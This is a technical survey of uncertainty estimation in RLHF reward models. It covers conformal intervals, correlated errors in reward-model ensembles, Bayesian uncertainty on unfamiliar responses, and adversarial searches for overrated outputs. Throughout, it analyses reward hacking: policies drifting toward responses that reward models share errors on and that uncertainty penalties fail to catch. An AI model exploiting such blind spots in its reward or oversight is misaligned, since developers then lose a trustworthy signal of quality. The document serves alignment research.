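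Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a version in which the interval's width varies by response. Their method, UARM, predicts evenly spaced quantiles of a response's rating, so the rating should be equally likely to fall in each gap between neighboring quantiles. For each calibration response, UARM tries the narrowest single gap, then the narrowest block of two adjacent gaps, and so on until the block contains the actual rating. It then finds the number of gaps that is enough for 90 percent of the calibration responses, and uses the narrowest block of that many gaps as the interval for each new response. The method needs ratings because a comparison between responses doesn't provide a reward value to check the interval against.

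During policy training, UARM multiplies each response's influence by S/(S + N), where S is the estimated variance of the true rewards for that prompt and N is a noise variance based on the response's interval. The formula for N divides the full width of the interval by 1.64, but for a normal distribution it should divide half the width, so N is four times too large.

Pan and colleagues prove that coverage approaches 90 percent for individual responses, not just on average, if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. But in that case the reward model has nothing left to learn about the ratings, and the interval's width reflects only how much they vary. UARM would then reduce the influence of responses such as the retirement verses just because raters disagree about them.

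On three datasets, UARM predicted ratings more accurately than the alternatives on the half of responses to which each method assigned the least uncertainty. On HelpSteer, it explained 54.3 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 52.7 percent for the best alternatives. These results partly reflect how well each method's uncertainty estimates rank responses by error, but they also depend on how accurate its predictions are. The paper reports no coverage figures. Its abstract claims that UARM reduces reward hacking, but all the experiments are offline. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work and acknowledges that a large shift during policy optimization could make the intervals less reliable.

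### Why optimization breaks the guarantee

Optimized responses aren't exchangeable with the calibration responses, because the optimizer favors responses with high scores. The earlier example with normal noise shows how much this matters. Quality and noise each have a variance of 1, and the score is their sum. Before selection, an interval centered on the score and extending 1.64 in each direction contains the true quality 90 percent of the time. So does an interval centered on half the score and extending 1.16 in each direction.

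| Responses drawn | Coverage of score ± 1.64 | Coverage of half the score ± 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 75% | 90% |
| 100 | 44% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 90% |

Half the score is the correct posterior mean, and its error doesn't depend on the score, so selecting responses by score doesn't reduce the coverage of intervals centered on it. Conformal prediction would give both kinds of interval 90 percent coverage on held-out responses, but that result doesn't show which kind will keep its coverage after selection.

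*Is novelty predictable?* (2023) compares conformal intervals with Bayesian posteriors in protein design. A conformal interval depends on the algorithm that chose the protein, while a Bayesian posterior depends only on the model and the data. For reward models, the posterior's guarantee therefore still holds after responses are selected, provided the assumptions about the rewards are correct. The conformal guarantee doesn't need those assumptions, but it requires the developer to account for how the responses were chosen.

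*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to adjust conformal prediction when the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and labels doesn't. It weights each calibration error by how much more likely its input is under the new distribution than under the old one. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to cases where a trained model chooses the new inputs. In its experiments, the probability of choosing a protein is proportional to e^(λ × predicted fitness). The ideal policy under a KL penalty has a similar form, but also multiplies by the probability under the starting policy. If the calibration data are separate from the training data, the simpler 2019 method is enough.

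For a language model, the developer can often calculate the weights, but strong optimization puts nearly all the weight on a few high-scoring responses. With best-of-100 sampling, 1,000 weighted calibration responses provide about as much information as 20 unweighted ones. With best-of-1,000, they provide about as much as two, and a 90 percent interval would usually be infinitely wide.

Using the intervals to choose a policy also adds a dependence that "nullifies coverage guarantees", as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Conformal Policy Control*. If a developer estimates the risk of many policies and picks the most aggressive one that looks safe, the choice favors policies whose risk is underestimated, which is the optimizer's curse again. Prinster and colleagues instead use labeled outputs from a trusted policy to set a limit on how much more probable the new policy can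 make any response than the trusted policy does.

Other methods adjust the intervals as new labels arrive. *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026) studies them in reinforcement learning that searches for neural network designs, where exchangeability is "violated by construction". These methods guarantee coverage only as a long-run average, so coverage can be poor for a while after the policy changes.

### Errors too rare to affect the average

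Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one response in 1,000 and is accurate on the rest. About 0.2 percent of held-out comparisons include an overrated response, so these responses can change the expected calibration error by at most 0.002 and lower interval coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points. Even if the model gives them its lowest uncertainty, they reduce the rank correlation between uncertainty and error by only about 0.006.

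With best-of-1,000, the chance of drawing at least one overrated response is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 percent

If overrated responses outscore all the others, the developer gets one on 63 percent of prompts, compared with 9.5 percent with best-of-100 and 1.6 percent with best-of-16.

A bigger test set doesn't solve this if the developer looks only at averages. A random sample of 3,000 responses has a 95 percent chance of including at least one that is overrated, but the developer would have to examine the largest errors individually to notice it. The problem can be worse with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. As Liu and colleagues note, the policy may move toward responses that never appeared in the preference data, so testing on held-out data could find no errors of this kind.

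### Good agreement, poor choices

Landesberg's (2026) *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows that even without rare errors, scores that agree with labels overall can be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over all the responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. It picked the best response 31.6 percent of the time, not much better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its choices achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have made.

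Differences between prompts accounted for 81 percent of the variance in the labels and 74 percent in the scores. If every answer to a hard question is poor, a judge that gives them all low scores raises the overall correlation, but those scores don't help anyone choose among the answers. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and 67 percent of pairs tied.

Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores without changing the order of the scores, which raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but left the benefit from selection almost unchanged. On a set of matched pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21 to 61 percent. This gain didn't carry over to choosing among four responses in a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, where comparing every pair achieved 12 percent of the possible improvement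 and scoring each response separately achieved 26 percent.

The judge's uncertainty estimates were badly calibrated but still somewhat informative. Its 95 percent intervals contained the reference label only 74 percent of the time, but they tended to be wider on prompts where replacing the judge's choice with the best response would help most (correlation 0.26).

Preference data compare answers to the same prompt, so a calibration plot for preference probabilities largely avoids this problem. Results that pool ratings from many prompts, such as UARM's, are more exposed to it. Landesberg studied a single round of selection with a fixed judge, and the reference labels are only a proxy for quality.

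### What a good calibration plot licenses

A good calibration plot justifies using the predicted probabilities on new comparisons whose prompts, responses and raters are similar to those in the held-out set. A developer can use these probabilities to identify close calls, predict how often raters will agree, or estimate how often one model's answers will beat another's. A bad plot reveals a problem before optimization begins.

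For mild optimization, a developer can count individual errors as well as check averages. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as probable as it was under the starting policy. If a fraction ε of the starting policy's responses are badly overrated, the chance that the selected response is one of them is therefore at most nε. A developer who labels 3,000 random responses from that policy and finds none badly overrated can be 95 percent confident that ε is below 0.1 percent. The chance is then at most 1.6 percent for best-of-16, but the same labels give no useful limit for best-of-1,000, where the bound reaches 100 percent.

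## Errors that all the reward models share

Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors that some of them avoid. If they all overrate confident answers, for example, a penalty based on disagreement will barely lower the scores of those answers.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose J reward models score a response, and the score from model j is

r_j = q + c + u_j

Here q is the response's true quality, c is the error that all the models share, and u_j is the error of model j alone. Both c and the u_j vary from response to response, average zero and are independent of one another. If each model's total error, c + u_j, has variance σ², and any two models' total errors have correlation ρ, then c has variance ρσ² and each u_j has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

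Averaging the scores leaves c unchanged but divides the variance of the individual errors by J, so

variance of the mean's error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J)

To measure disagreement, subtract the mean score from each model's score. Quality and the shared error both cancel, leaving only the individual errors. The average squared difference is

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/J)

The expected variance among the members' predictions and the expected squared error of their mean add up to σ², the expected squared error of a single member. So among ensembles of the same size whose members are equally accurate, the ones whose members disagree least have the least accurate means.

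Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive both formulas. They also calculate an ensemble's effective size, which is the number of independent models whose mean would be equally accurate:

effective size = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The table is for five models with σ² = 1.

| Error correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
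| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

If the errors of five reward models have a correlation of 0.6, their mean keeps 68 percent of a single model's error variance, and their disagreement reflects only the other 32 percent. The five models reduce error variance about as much as 1.5 independent models would, and adding more of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.6, or 1.67. A developer who used the disagreement as the variance of the mean's error would report a standard deviation of 0.57 times a single model's, instead of the correct 0.82. If the errors are normally distributed, the developer's 95 percent intervals would contain the true quality only 82 percent of the time, even before any optimization.

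These figures are averages over many responses, but a pessimistic reward relies on disagreement to identify the particular responses that the ensemble overrates. If the errors are normally distributed and equally variable on every response, disagreement can't identify these responses and the penalty only adds noise, because the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent. Disagreement becomes informative when errors are larger on some kinds of response than on others, but it helps detect shared errors only if they are larger on the same responses as the models' individual errors.

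One theoretical argument for ensembles assumes that the models share no error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy optimized against the average of J reward models approaches the quality of one optimized against the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. The proof requires the average over all possible training runs to equal the true reward on every response, so c must be zero everywhere. Otherwise the average approaches q + c as the ensemble grows, and adding models reduces the noise in the policy's target without removing the shared error.

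### Why scores alone can't identify shared error

A developer might hope to find c by analyzing the scores more cleverly. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that this is impossible without further assumptions. Take any function h that assigns a number to each response, and define

new quality = q + h

new shared error = c − h

The two changes cancel, so every model's score and every measure of disagreement stay the same. But the error of the ensemble mean changes by −h, and h can be anything.

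Suppose five models all score a piece of legal advice at 2. The advice's true quality may be 2, or it may be −1 with all five models overrating it by 3. No statistic calculated from the scores can distinguish these cases, and adding a sixth model with the same error wouldn't help.

Preference labels come from outside the models, so they rule out some choices of the shared error h, but only for the kinds of response that people have labeled. A function that is zero on all of those responses and large on the ones that optimization produces fits the labels equally well. An ensemble can therefore pass every test on held-out preferences and still have a large shared error on optimized responses.

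Without outside evidence, a method has to assume something about the form that shared errors take. *CARE* (2026) treats judges' scores as a mixture of hidden factors, some for quality and some for shared confounders, and proves that it can separate them without labels if the scores have the right structure. One version assumes that the dominant factor is quality, so it would presumably mistake length for quality if the judges responded more strongly to length.

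### What varied seeds reveal

Eisenstein and colleagues showed how much error reward models still share when the models differ only by chance. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries consistent with the article.

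In one experiment on Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter reward model was used to select the best of 64 responses. Selection raised the average score from that model from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning seeds gave the selected summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. The improvement was therefore about 11 percent smaller when measured by models that shared pretraining, and 24 percent smaller when measured by separately pretrained models. The first comparison revealed less than half of the exaggeration that the second did. Neither figure includes exaggeration common to all 25 models.

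Ensembles of separately pretrained models therefore did better. The table shows how often the chosen responses beat the starting policy's, as scored by a larger T5 reward model.

| Reward used to choose (3-billion-parameter models) | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
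| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The pessimistic rules did slightly worse than the plain mean here, though they came out slightly ahead on summaries with the smallest reward models.

Pretraining the reward models separately reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but did not prevent it. When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, using the smallest reward models on the assistant task, the evaluator's score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for the mean of five fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the mean of five pretraining seeds.

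The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on those data, to compare responses, they found more overoptimization. The T5 evaluator had probably learned some of the same errors it was meant to detect.

They also identified five changes in the policies' writing that ensembles did not prevent:

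- On the assistant task, the share of replies that contained lists rose to about 50 percent. In the preference data it was about 8 percent, for preferred and rejected replies alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although raters had preferred summaries that were only slightly longer.
- The longest stretch of text that Reddit summaries had in common with the original post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
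- News summaries included fewer numbers.

The changes to the news summaries are the clearest case of a shared error. A summary with fewer details has fewer to get wrong, so every reward model trained to detect inconsistencies can favor vague summaries. Ensembles brought little improvement on that task. An error can also affect a policy trained against an ensemble when only some of the members share it, as happened with lists. For three of the five members, the policy trained against that member alone came to use lists about half the time, and so did the policy trained against the ensemble's mean.

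Eisenstein and colleagues tracked these changes only for the ensemble's mean, so the curves don't show what a pessimistic rule would have done. Nobody asked people to rate the changed responses either, and a list or a longer summary can be an improvement. Even so, the results are less favorable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, who used artificial labels from a single gold model.

### Correlated errors across companies

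Even language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and reward models with the same architecture and training data could share unusually many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

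In the 71-model dataset, more accurate models had more similar errors. Accuracy mattered more than coming from the same company, which raised agreement on errors by only about 2 percentage points. For two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted regression predicts agreement of about 74 percent. Part of this agreement may come from questions with a wrong answer key, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Random guessing is also a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are tempting to everyone.

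*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-size formula to nine language-model judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, and their answers were scored against the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. On preference pairs from RewardBench, they were equivalent to 2.0. Their majority vote on those pairs was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best single judge.

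When all nine judges gave the same answer to a question about sentences, that answer was wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Their agreement was therefore much weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was wrong on 37 percent of the questions that divided the judges.

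Choosing one judge from each family did not help. Judges from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the correlation to 0.46. With one exception, more sophisticated methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. The exception was unstable, doing better than that on one dataset and worse than a simple majority vote on another.

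A panel with a low effective size can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, but the votes alone didn't show which model was right.

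The effective size also depends on what the panel is used for. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth about two votes for getting the majority answer right. For reproducing how human opinion divided on each question, they were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 human labels, depending on the dataset. A developer should therefore measure effective size on the kind of decision the reward models will make. None of these studies measured it on responses from a policy trained against the panel.

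### What optimization does to the shared error

An optimizer that maximizes the mean score favors responses with a large shared error, because averaging doesn't reduce that error. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage for best-of-n. Let v be the variance of the mean's error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. If z is the error on a candidate, then for any λ > 0 the average of the largest of n errors satisfies

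E[max z] ≤ (1/λ) log(n × e^(λ²v/2)) = (log n)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log n / v), which gives

average overstatement ≤ √(2v log n)

The selected response's true quality is also, on average, at most twice this amount below that of the best candidate.

The earlier example shows how loose the bound is. Quality and each reward model's error both have variance 1, and the developer picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses.

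| Reward | v | Bound on overstatement | Actual overstatement | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 3.03 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five models, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 2.50 | 1.32 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited models, correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 2.35 | 1.19 | 1.98 |
| Five independent models | 0.20 | 1.36 | 0.46 | 2.29 |

With five correlated models, the shared error accounts for 1.16 of the 1.32 overstatement. The models disagree no more about the selected responses than about random ones, so their disagreement can't be used to detect the problem. The ensemble reduces the overstatement by 26 percent but raises true quality by only 9 percent.

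Afrin and Shihab found a similar pattern in real reward models. They compared one reward model with a panel of four from three families, using a separate reward model to measure quality. With best-of-32 sampling from one small language model, the panel reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80, but the loss in quality relative to the best candidate fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. The panel had an effective size of about 1.5 models.

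They then tested six ways of combining five reward models on grade-school math problems, where answers can be checked exactly. For each of 120 test problems, each method chose one of 32 answers from a 360-million-parameter model. The plain mean chose a correct answer 12 times. Taking the lowest score, penalizing uncertainty and weighting the models based on their error covariance each succeeded 13 times, CARE succeeded 11 times, and the best single model succeeded 9 times. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

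This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because only 44 of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. The researchers could easily have missed a substantially better method. They did detect a benefit from ensembling itself. The full ensemble's success rate was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average for the five single models, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

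### Measuring shared error from outside

Estimating v requires an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the reward models. If the anchor is noisy, subtracting it from every model's score adds the same noise to every estimated error, so the noise looks like shared error. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, an anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63 when the true v was 0.625, while disagreement between the models did not change. The anchor for their measured effective size of 1.5 was another reward model, so that figure may be too low.

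A second anchor can remove this bias. Let z be the error of the ensemble mean, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two anchors. If all three are uncorrelated, then

Cov(z − η₁, z − η₂) = Var(z) = v

In the simulation, this gave 0.623. The assumption is essential, though. If the ensemble and both anchors overrate long answers by the same amount, that error cancels in z − η₁ and z − η₂, so the estimate leaves it out.

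Afrin and Shihab turn the estimate into a certificate, meaning an upper limit on the selected response's error that holds with a stated probability. For each of m prompts, they draw two responses and calculate how much the ensemble's score minus the anchor changes from one response to the other. Half the average product of these changes for the two anchors estimates v. With all scores between 0 and 1, they add a safety margin of

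4√(log(1/δ)/(2m))

where δ is the permitted chance that the limit on v is too low.

For the math problems, m was 80 pairs and δ was 0.025. The median estimate of v was 0.017, but the safety margin was 0.61. The certificate was valid in all 855 combinations of panel, method and n, but it was uninformative because each limit was as large as the largest error the scoring scale allowed. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 3,000 pairs, and reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000. The margin is calculated from the range of the scores and ignores the observed variation in the products, so a method that used both might need far fewer pairs.

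The test used the exact answer check as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The check has no error, so using it for both anchors would have given a valid estimate without assuming anything about the reward model. The two-anchor method is most useful where no exact check exists, but good anchors are also harder to find there. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

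### Ways to reduce shared error

Making the models more different helps more than adding similar ones. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, going from five models to an unlimited number lowers the variance of the mean's error from 0.68 to 0.60. Keeping five models but halving the correlation lowers it to 0.44.

Varying the pretraining is the way to reduce shared errors that has the best experimental support. Using different base models may go further than changing the seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma consistently differed in their values, even when trained on the same preference data. An ensemble built only on Llama would share Llama's biases, while in a mixed ensemble some of those biases would show up as disagreement between the models.

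But mixing base models is not enough by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on math problems against the average judgment of four models from different families. The policy's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the average judgment kept getting more favorable. One of the four judges was the policy itself, and the paper used a plain mean, so a pessimistic rule or a more independent panel might still do better.

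Developers can also choose panel members that differ from one another. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised a measure of the panels' diversity by 25 to 56 percent and the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose the replacements and measured the gains on the same questions, so some of the gain in accuracy may be luck.

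The effect of collecting preference data from different sources is less clear. Reward models trained on two groups of raters will disagree about length if only one group likes long answers, but they will share an error if both groups trust confident answers too much. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work that trained two reward models on separate parts of one preference dataset. The models' scores diverged as a policy was trained against one of them. Both models had the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the true error. Different data also may not fix errors of extrapolation, such as the preference for lists, which did not appear in the original preference data.

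Of these remedies, only an outside anchor can reveal an error that every model shares, and even a noisy anchor helps. Suppose a human rating has an error variance of 1, the same as a single reward model, but its error is independent of the models' errors. Combining it with the mean of the five correlated models, using the best weights, lowers the error variance from 0.68 to 0.40. Adding more reward models with the same correlation could not lower it below 0.60.

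## Uncertainty on responses unlike the training data

A pessimistic reward works only if its uncertainty estimates rise on responses that the preference data never covered. Bayesian models do not guarantee this, although researchers have widely assumed that they do. Data reduce uncertainty only about the questions they bear on. For other questions, the prior, the architecture and the learned features determine how uncertain the model is, and a developer can easily get all three wrong.

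### What determines uncertainty far from the data

A model's uncertainty rises away from the training data only if the functions that fit the data disagree there. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, show this with a simple example of a model that allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once data from a narrow range of inputs rule out one function, the model has no uncertainty about any input, however unfamiliar.

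The prior decides whether they do. Suppose a response's reward depends only on its length x, and one observation reveals the reward at x = 1 exactly. If the prior allows only straight lines through the origin, this observation fixes the slope, so the uncertainty is zero at every length, including x = 1,000. Now suppose the prior is a Gaussian process, which treats the rewards at different lengths as jointly normal. Let each reward have variance 1, and let two rewards have correlation e^(−d²/2) when the lengths differ by d. The standard deviation at distance d from the observation is then

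√(1 − e^(−d²))

The uncertainty is 0.47 at d = 0.5, 0.80 at d = 1 and 0.99 at d = 2, where it is almost back to its prior value. Both models fit the observation perfectly.

D'Angelo and Henning found that common neural networks lack this second behavior. They studied infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian inference can be exact, and checked the results on networks of ordinary size. With the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, the uncertainty did not follow the data even with exact inference. With a cosine activation, the network behaved nearly like the Gaussian process above. The problems were small and two-dimensional, but the results show that a better approximation to the posterior would not necessarily help.

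In a test with images, the infinitely wide ReLU network learned to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. Its highest uncertainty on a digit was much higher than its lowest on a picture of clothing. This is weak evidence about typical images, but the extremes matter because an optimizer searches for them.

A Bayesian last layer behaves more like the straight line. Its standard deviation grows in proportion to the size of a response's features, at a rate set by comparisons of ordinary responses. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 comparisons between responses differing by one unit of length that each unit adds 0.5 to the reward. With a prior precision of 1, the standard deviation is about 0.065 per unit. For a response ten units longer, the model predicts an improvement of 5, with a 95 percent interval from 3.7 to 6.3. It would give the same interval even if readers stopped wanting more length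 after two units. Many language models also rescale their features to a roughly fixed magnitude before the last layer, which limits the uncertainty however strange the text is.

A prior that predicts well can still give low uncertainty far from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with the Gaussian process above and with one that assumes the function repeats. The periodic prior cut the average test error from 0.029 to 0.014 and made the training data more probable, but its uncertainty did not rise outside the range of the data. That confidence is justified if the function keeps repeating there, but the training data can't show whether it does. Laplace-LoRA chooses its prior precision by how probable it makes the training data, which can't show whether its confidence is justified on responses unlike that data.

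Newer experiments show similar failures. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities with little or no uncertainty for inputs far from the data, however much training data they had, while a Gaussian process gave probabilities near 50 percent. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that uncertainty did not rise in two ReLU networks in a region without data.

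Bayesian methods can still help when data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) used at most 5,000 training images and found that Bayesian scores detected images unlike the training data better than the corresponding non-Bayesian scores. A small dataset rules out fewer functions, so the remaining functions have more room to disagree.

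### Accurate posteriors can predict badly

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied Bayesian networks with a close to exact posterior. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that needs so much computation that even small image classifiers took several hours on eight GPUs. On ordinary test photographs, a Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On heavily pixelated versions, it was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the conventional network. Another Bayesian network, trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, was almost 20 points less accurate than a conventional one.

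The explanation starts with pixels that are black in every training image. Their value is zero, so the weights that multiply them never affect a prediction during training, and the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. When noise lights up these pixels in a test image, the Bayesian network multiplies them by random weights. In a conventionally trained network, the penalty on large weights has pushed the unused ones to zero, so the noise has no effect. Izmailov and colleagues show that the same problem arises whenever the training inputs obey a linear relationship, such as two features that are always equal.

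These are failures of accuracy, and random weights still produce disagreement, but the prior alone determines how much. If no response in the preference data has a footnote, the penalty on footnotes depends on a prior variance that the developer probably chose for other reasons.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a remedy that could make a pessimistic reward worse. They give a low prior variance to first-layer weights that respond only to directions missing from the training data. This improves accuracy on shifted images, but it also removes most of the disagreement about those directions. The model's predictions on unfamiliar inputs become steadier, and its uncertainty estimates become a less reliable sign that it has no data on them.

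### When a strange response has familiar features

A prior that reverts to high uncertainty away from the data can still fail if it measures distance between learned features. The network may map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, and the model then gives both the same prediction with the same confidence. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes this problem, feature collapse, in Gaussian processes built on neural networks, and argues that the usual training objective directly encourages it.

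Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', because the training task didn't require the network to separate them. A standard measure of distance from the training features placed a random dog image farther away than a random image from the three training classes only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

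The problem also affected networks trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and foreign images to tell their features apart. Even this classifier made many errors on the harder datasets, and no method that uses only the features could be expected to do much better. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the distance measure's detection score by more than 10 points on average. But directions that helped detect one foreign dataset hurt detection of others, so choosing them required knowing what kind of foreign images to expect.

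The distance in these tests has nearly the same form as the last-layer variance, so a reward model with frozen features can have the same problem. Reward models start from language models, whose features are much richer than those of a three-category image classifier, so collapse should be less severe. But preference training does not specifically preserve distinctions that never affected raters' choices.

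### Disagreement shrinks in larger models

The members of an ensemble can have different features, but they may disagree less as they get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divided 24 image classifiers into groups and treated each group's average prediction as one model. Averaging 12 independent predictions divides their variance by 12, so groups of that size would show only about 8 percent of the original disagreement. As expected, the groups disagreed less as they got larger, even on images of house numbers, which none of the classifiers had seen in training. Detection of these images also became slightly worse.

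Kirsch suspects that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Two results fit this hypothesis but don't prove it. In ensembles of ten digit classifiers, the networks disagreed less as they got wider, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although accuracy barely changed. Kirsch also extracted ten subnetworks from a single wide network, and they disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks.

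Disagreement can be smaller and still be as informative. In Kirsch's digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing. The earlier results of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues on next-token prediction also support this. But a penalty depends on the size of the disagreement as well as on how it ranks responses. If disagreement shrinks faster than the reward model's errors do, a multiplier tuned on a small reward model will be too weak for a large one.

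### Why optimization is harsher than an ordinary shift

These image experiments all use test data, such as pixelated photographs, chosen without regard to the model's errors. An optimizer with a pessimistic reward searches for responses with high predicted reward and low estimated uncertainty, so it can select responses that the reward model confidently overrates.

Suppose 1 percent of a policy's responses are strange and badly overrated, and the uncertainty estimate catches nine in ten of them. The ones it misses, 0.1 percent of all responses, look familiar. If these outscore all the others, the chance of selecting a badly overrated response is as follows.

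| Responses drawn | No penalty | Penalty that catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The penalty lets the developer draw ten times as many responses at the same risk, but the errors it misses still turn up with enough optimization, and reinforcement learning can make them common. Suppose the uncaught responses have a pessimistic reward 4 points above all others, and the KL penalty has a weight of τ = 0.5. The ideal policy multiplies their probability relative to other responses by e^8, or about 2,981, so their share rises from 0.1 percent to 75 percent.

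An average detection rate measured on a fixed set of strange responses therefore isn't enough. D'Angelo and Henning propose generating inputs with low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data, which is closer to what an optimizer does. They demonstrated this test on two-dimensional data. For a reward model, a developer could train a policy to write responses with low estimated uncertainty and then read them. If many were nonsense, the estimates would be unsafe to optimize against.

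### Searching for overrated responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to search for a reward model's errors directly. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, the adversarial policy maximizes

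R₁ − λR₂

provided that R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it gets a large penalty. The weight λ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments, so the search puts most of its effort into finding responses that the second model dislikes.

The researchers first used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label data for 8-billion-parameter proxies. Under their strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the proxy scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Training a policy too long against the proxy succeeded on 1.3 percent, because most of the policy's responses were still good apart from minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

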